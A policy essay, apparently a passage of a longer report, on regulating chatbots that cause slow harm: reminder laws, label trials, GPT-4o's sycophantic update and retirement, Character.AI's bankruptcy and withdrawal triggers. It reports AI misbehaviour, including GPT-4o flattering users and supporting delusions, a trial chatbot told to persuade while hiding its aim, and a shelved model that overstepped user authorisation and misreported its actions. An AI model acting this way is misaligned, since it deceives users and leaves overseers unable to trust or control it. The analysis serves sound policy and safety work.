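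Other states vary the timing. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Washington does not require a prompt to take a break.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It replaces SB 243's rules for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start six months later (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The old break reminder ends when the law takes effect, so California may have no mandatory break reminder for children in the first half of 2027.

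A three-hour timer measures the length of one session, which may have little to do with slow harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every evening spends about 120 hours a year on it without ever setting off the timer. In the joint trial by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. The daily limit in Adam's Law comes closer to measuring cumulative exposure, but the count resets each day.

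Two recent studies also suggest that session length is the wrong measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that the frequency of young adults' chatbot use, and changes in that use, may indicate dependence better than session length does. The data were self-reported, so they cannot show whether dependence or these patterns of use came first.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that preference for human support fell by 10.3% among people assigned to have daily personal conversations with AI and by 5.4% among those assigned open-ended conversations. The study argues that such shifts do not require extreme use. A timer that triggers only after a very long session could therefore miss them.

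### Do the reminders work?

Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Bores, a state lawmaker, on the reasoning behind New York's reminder. He argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts a growing attachment.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test of this idea, a July 2026 trial with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim.

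| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| AI-generated, with the aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion or to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of every group realised that they had been talking to an AI. Disclosing the aim gave people new information and halved the effect.

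This was one short conversation about politics, so it does not show whether hourly reminders would weaken an attachment that had grown over months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of disclosing the aim may fade as people get used to it. Nobody seems to have tested the three-hour reminder in a trial, although several states already require it.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, so a reminder of this could encourage them to confide more. It could also distress someone whose only source of support is the chatbot. They fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to die to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the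 last message of a young person who died by suicide.

This argument rests on related studies and a single tragic case, so it does not establish how often reminders cause distress. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial did not measure distress, so it cannot settle the question. A reminder to take a break may also be safer than a reminder that the chatbot is not real, because it does not cast doubt on the value of the relationship. It would be sensible to test both on frequent users before more states require them.

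### Social media labels and free speech

States have gone further with social media. Minnesota requires a mental health warning on the login page, and New York's S4505 requires warning messages written by the state. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is challenging both laws. It sued New York on 13 November 2026 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The group argues that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment by turning companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*).

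NetChoice stresses in its Minnesota complaint that scholars still dispute the effects of social media on mental health, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). The dispute matters because American courts accept a compulsory statement more readily when it is factual and uncontroversial. A label claiming that AI advice gradually damages relationships would be hard to defend, since the trials so far have found little sign of it. A label showing how many conversations the user has had would be much easier to defend.

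### A label for cumulative use

Consider again the woman who asks a chatbot about her husband every Sunday. After ten weeks, it could show her a notice like this:

> You have asked about your husband every week for the past ten weeks. Most of the answers supported your view, and none addressed his. Is there someone you could ask who knows you both?

The notice avoids the main flaw in the bromide caution because it is based on a record instead of her opinion of her own judgement. Producing it would require monitoring like the running totals described in the previous section. The notice also gives her information she may not have, as the disclosure of the chatbot's aim did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. The suggestion to ask someone else works like the 10-day limit on phenacetin, after which people could continue if they consulted a doctor.

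The second opinion should usually come from a person. Another chatbot might well agree with her, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often took the user's side. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of earlier research, also advises guiding users towards human contact and considering when to limit use. But a prompt to talk to family could endanger someone whose family is the problem, so it should also suggest a counsellor or a helpline.

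The notice could still fail. A woman already convinced that her husband does not care may read "ten weeks" as proof of how long he has neglected her. The summary will also be inaccurate if the software misjudges which answers agreed with her.

### Habituation, intrusion and blame

People will soon stop noticing a warning that appears too often. Someone who uses a companion chatbot every day in New York will see the same opening message up to 365 times a year. The earlier model of the marriage gives an idea of how much this weakens a warning. With no warning, after 26 weeks of sycophantic answers whose effect does not fade, the woman is 95% sure that her husband does not care. If a warning permanently halved the weight she gave each answer, she would be 81% sure. But if the warning's own effect halved every four weeks, she would be 93% sure.

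The best protection against habituation is to show the notice rarely, but it is hard to choose who should see it. Suppose it appears when someone asks about one subject in five separate weeks, and 500,000 people reach that threshold in a month. Many of them will be asking for ordinary reasons, such as learning Spanish or managing diabetes. If advice is misleading 2% of them, 490,000 notices will go to people who do not need them. A company could limit the notices to subjects such as relationships and health, and show each one only once unless the pattern gets worse.

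That would make the notices more intrusive, because the software would have to classify people's most private conversations. A violent husband who picked up his wife's phone could learn that she had been asking about him for ten weeks. Users should therefore be able to turn the summaries off, hide them behind a password, or get one only on request. For children, Adam's Law requires chatbots to stop using past conversations by default. But the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, which might permit such a summary.

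Warnings can also shift blame from the company to the user, as they did to the benefit of cigarette makers. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that federal warning rules barred smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in cigarette advertising after 1969. California's SB 243 avoids this problem for chatbots because its duties add to a company's other legal obligations rather than replace them. Any law that requires a usage summary should include the same provision. Otherwise, a company could leave its model sycophantic and argue that it had warned its users.

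Lawmakers should also require evidence that a notice helps. From 2028, companies covered by Adam's Law must test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. That is useful, but people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial noticed and remembered the AI label, and it still changed nothing. A better test would be to show the notice to a random half of eligible users and ask everyone a month later whether they had discussed the problem with another person. If 20% normally do, about 2,900 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 23%.

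## Withdrawing or changing an AI model that does slow harm

A warning leaves the product as it was. When that is not enough, drug regulators and manufacturers can go further, and chatbot companies have a counterpart for each step:

| Response | With a drug | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Keep bromide for severe epilepsy, under a specialist | Bar children, or limit hours or subjects |
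| Reformulation | Take the bromide out of Bromo-Seltzer | Retrain the model or rewrite its instructions |
| Suspension | Stop sales during an investigation | Return users to an earlier version |
| Permanent withdrawal | Take rofecoxib off the market | Retire the model |

A company that runs its own model can do any of these within days, whereas withdrawn medicines stayed on sale for a median of six years after the first report of harm, but someone has to decide to act. OpenAI changed, rolled back, removed, restored and finally retired its GPT-4o model within ten months. In that time, nobody established whether the model had done slow harm.

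### GPT-4o from April 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports from users, some of whom had seen it support delusions.

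By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving all users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

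Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models had a section against it, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results over their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

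GPT-4o remained in use for months after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of a second removal, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the date in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and said the model would stay available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A companion app could therefore keep offering GPT-4o after ChatGPT had stopped.

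OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because its newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not mention harm. By then it faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). That AI-generated summary presents the lawsuits as a reason for the retirement, which is plausible but not supported by OpenAI's notice. Most people stopped taking bromide because something newer had replaced it, and the same may be true of GPT-4o. Replacing a product this way can protect users without establishing whether the old one was injuring them.

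### Why people noticed the update within days

Everyone received the April update within two days, and regular users could compare it with the model they had used earlier that week. One screenshot of an absurd compliment was enough to show the problem.

If a model gradually changes its users, they have no such comparison. They start at different times, so they don't all get worse in the same week, and the harm appears in their lives rather than in the chatbot's answers. In the earlier model of the marriage, a week of sycophantic answers only raises the woman's suspicion of her husband from 50% to 53%. A week-long test would probably miss this, and she might well give the answers a thumbs-up. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

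A model can also get worse gradually without any single update looking bad. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If reviewers approved any update that scored no more than 3 points worse for sycophancy than the previous version, five updates could add 15 points without failing a test. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing every new version with the same earlier version.

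The rollback had a similar limitation. OpenAI had good evidence that the update was worse than its predecessor, but that did not show the predecessor was safe to use for months. Most of the dated cases of suspected harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed began in the spring and summer of 2025, so some probably began after the rollback.

### What users lost

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to GPT-4o. Users who asked OpenAI in August 2025 to restore the model said they liked its warmth and needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

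The 0.1% of users who still chose the model in January could have been 800,000 people, if OpenAI was counting all 800 million weekly users. The number is smaller if it was counting only the people who used ChatGPT that day. The group probably included many of the most attached users, since others had had months to move to a newer model.

Users' distress at losing GPT-4o is poor evidence about whether it was good for them, because people can miss a friend who helped them or a sedative that was making them ill. But it shows that withdrawing a model can itself do harm, which may be greatest for people with few others to talk to.

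Doctors often reduce epilepsy drugs and some sedatives in steps, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures. A company could also withdraw a model in steps, first closing it to new users. This would limit the number of people exposed without taking the model away from anyone already attached to it. The company could then give existing users a few months' notice and, during that time, retrain the model to agree with them less but keep its warmth and style.

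OpenAI already does something like this for organisations. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which they can keep using some older models to finish projects. People who confide in a model every evening have at least as good a claim to a transition period.

Withdrawing a model gradually prolongs users' exposure to it, so if a model is encouraging people to kill themselves, the company should remove it at once. A gradual withdrawal makes more sense when harm builds up over many months, because a few more weeks add relatively little.

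### Character.AI and responsibility for old harm

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In November 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with these characters. It did this in stages, first limiting under-18s to two hours a day and then lowering the limit over several weeks.

An age limit works only if the company knows how old its users are. OpenAI uses software to estimate this, and it will wrongly restrict some adults and miss some children. Age is also only a rough guide to risk, as the woman who became delusional in Pierre and colleagues' case report was 26.

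Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The sale would include adults' accounts and chat histories but exclude those of under-18s. It still needed approval from the bankruptcy court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

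Character.AI had settled several lawsuits over teenagers by then. But people whose injuries develop slowly may not yet know they have a claim. In an American bankruptcy sale, the buyer usually takes the assets free of claims against the seller. Someone who in 2028 connects a breakdown with conversations from 2025 might find that the old company has no money left and the new one is not liable.

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, so the US Congress passed a law in 1994 that lets bankrupt asbestos companies set up trusts to pay people who fall ill later. The court could similarly set aside part of Character.AI's sale price for future claims and require the buyer to monitor users. However, the draft contract offered the assets "as-is" and omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set to protect users' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract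 omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

Deciding what to do with children's records is harder. The attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American ones. Keeping the chats from the buyer protects the children's privacy, but destroying them would remove the best evidence of what the children were exposed to. An independent archive could hold them and give access only to families and approved researchers. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a model can retain personal information from its training data, so deleting the chats would not necessarily undo the company's use of them.

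### Stopping a model before release

A company avoids most of these problems by stopping a harmful model before anyone uses it. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed this, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

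OpenAI had promised to do this after the sycophantic update, and it gave up a planned launch to keep that promise. But testers can find these faults by giving the model a task and checking its work. They could also measure how often a model takes the user's side, which might cause slow harm, but they could not find out in a few weeks what a year of such answers does to people.

### Models that people can download

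Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model without any connection to the developer. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator quoted by Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody could have rolled back an open model this way.

Even if a drug recall fails, exposure eventually ends because people use up the tablets or throw them away, but a downloaded AI model can be used indefinitely. The developer can remove the model from its website and publish a safer version, and hosting sites can delete their copies. This could prevent much of the harm, because many people use downloadable models through apps and online services that can switch to another version. It would not reach private copies or the modified versions that other people have made. Developers should therefore require stronger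 evidence of safety before they publish a model's weights than before they release a model they can later switch off.

### Who can order a withdrawal

No American agency has a general power to recall a chatbot. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device that is likely to cause serious injury or death, but most chatbots are not sold as medical devices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To show that a practice is unfair, it must prove that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the test suits slow harm. But emotional harm alone does not usually count, which could exclude much of what people fear from AI advice.

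The FTC has made companies destroy models. Jones describes two such orders, one against WW International and its Kurbo programme over children's data, and one against the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. Both orders concerned how the company had obtained or used the data, so the FTC did not have to show that the models had injured anyone. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena can produce evidence for a later order, but it does not take a model out of use.

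State attorneys general can sue and ask a court to stop a practice. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to adopt recall procedures with a record of success, citing a federal checklist for consumer product recalls, and to use them if they "cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs". They also asked the companies to notify users exposed to such outputs. The letter lists the 2025 bromide case among its examples of harm. It requested, but did not order, commitments by 16 January 2026, and warned that failing to add safeguards might break state laws.

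Governments can also apply pressure informally. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

The European Union has clearer powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a model injured a particular person. It is still unclear how much evidence of slow harm would be enough.

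European regulators have already acted on weaker evidence under other laws. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a TikTok scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, because the company had not first assessed whether the scheme was addictive. The Commission did not have to show that anyone had become addicted. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and later agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

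### Triggers fixed in advance

The attorneys general left it to each company to judge when it could no longer "stem" harmful outputs. They also defined a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, which every chatbot produces sometimes. A company needs a more precise rule, and should choose it before it has a popular model to defend. Such a rule could have three triggers:

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
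|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in a standard set of test conversations | 5 points worse than a fixed older version, in two tests | Block the release or roll it back within two days |
| Reports of delusions after months of use | 20 that independent clinicians have confirmed | Close the model to new users and complete a study within six months |
| Illness or separation among users in a long-term study | An increase that a second group confirms | Restrict, retrain or withdraw the model |

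The numbers are only examples. If the company misses the six-month deadline, the model should stay closed to new users. This would give the company a reason to finish the study. The makers of brominated vegetable oil lacked such a reason while their interim permission continued.

The triggers should be most sensitive just after a release. Under Page's rule, weaker evidence is enough when a restriction does little harm, and undoing a three-day-old update does users very little harm. If undoing it does a twentieth as much harm as leaving a harmful model unchanged, a 5% probability that the model is harmful justifies action. Once people have relied on a model for a year, withdrawing or changing it might do half as much harm as leaving a harmful model unchanged, and the threshold would be 33%.

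The first trigger would probably have stopped the April update to GPT-4o, because the flattery was obvious to ordinary users. That would have spared them about four days of it. This judgement relies partly on hindsight, since we now know what to measure. But OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy, so it could reasonably have tested for it.

The second trigger depends on detailed reports. Of the Human Line Project's 185 reports, 102 clearly described delusions, but only about a third of all the reports gave a length of use. If the reports arrived evenly between August 2025 and February 2026, the twentieth usable report would have come in around December, about two months before GPT-4o's retirement. If every report had given the length of use, the twentieth would have come by early October. Some reports may also have concerned other chatbots, which would have delayed the trigger further.

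The third trigger could not have worked, because nobody was following a large group of GPT-4o's users for long enough.

### Objections to triggers

A trigger could cause a model to be withdrawn even though it helps more people than it harms. This is a good reason to try retraining first, and to close a model to new users before withdrawing it from everyone.

After a withdrawal, people may also switch to something worse, as when methapyrilene replaced bromide. Suppose a share *m* of users switch to a product *k* times as harmful, while the rest switch to a harmless one. Total harm falls only if *mk* is less than 1. If the alternative is three times as harmful, total harm rises once more than a third of users switch to it. Regulators can reduce this risk by applying the same triggers to competing products, but they can do little about models that people have already downloaded.

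False alarms are easier to control. If a company tests a harmless model every week, and the model has a 2.5% chance of failing each test, there is a 73% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring the model to fail a second test, with new conversations, cuts this to about 3% if the two results are independent. An outside auditor should keep the test conversations secret, because the company could otherwise train its model to pass them without making it less sycophantic elsewhere.

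### Staggered withdrawal as a stopping test

Withdrawing a model can also help show whether it was harmful. The company could randomly assign consenting users to lose the model on different dates. If those who lose it first recover while the others do not, the model was probably contributing to their problems. Unlike an ordinary ban, this leaves a comparison group still using the model.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was not useful as a stopping test, because it lasted about a day and the people who went back to the model chose to do so.

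A useful test could take months. Some of the persuasion studies suggest that an effect on beliefs may have a half-life of about 16 weeks. At that rate, 16% of the effect would have faded four weeks after the switch, and half after 16 weeks. If an effect on loneliness faded at the same rate and was 0.1 standard deviations at full size, a four-week comparison would need about 62,000 people in each group to detect the recovery, and a 16-week comparison about 6,300. Some people would probably also feel worse at first because they missed the model, so an early decline would not show that the model had been good for them.

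Companies already change models without asking users, and switching users in random order adds little risk, but studying their health requires their consent. Random switch dates are fair only while it is uncertain whether the model does harm. An independent committee should monitor the results and end the test if the harm becomes clear, and the company should move anyone in immediate danger off the model at once. No company should put recovered users back on a suspect model to see whether they relapse, as Hodges's patient did on bromide.
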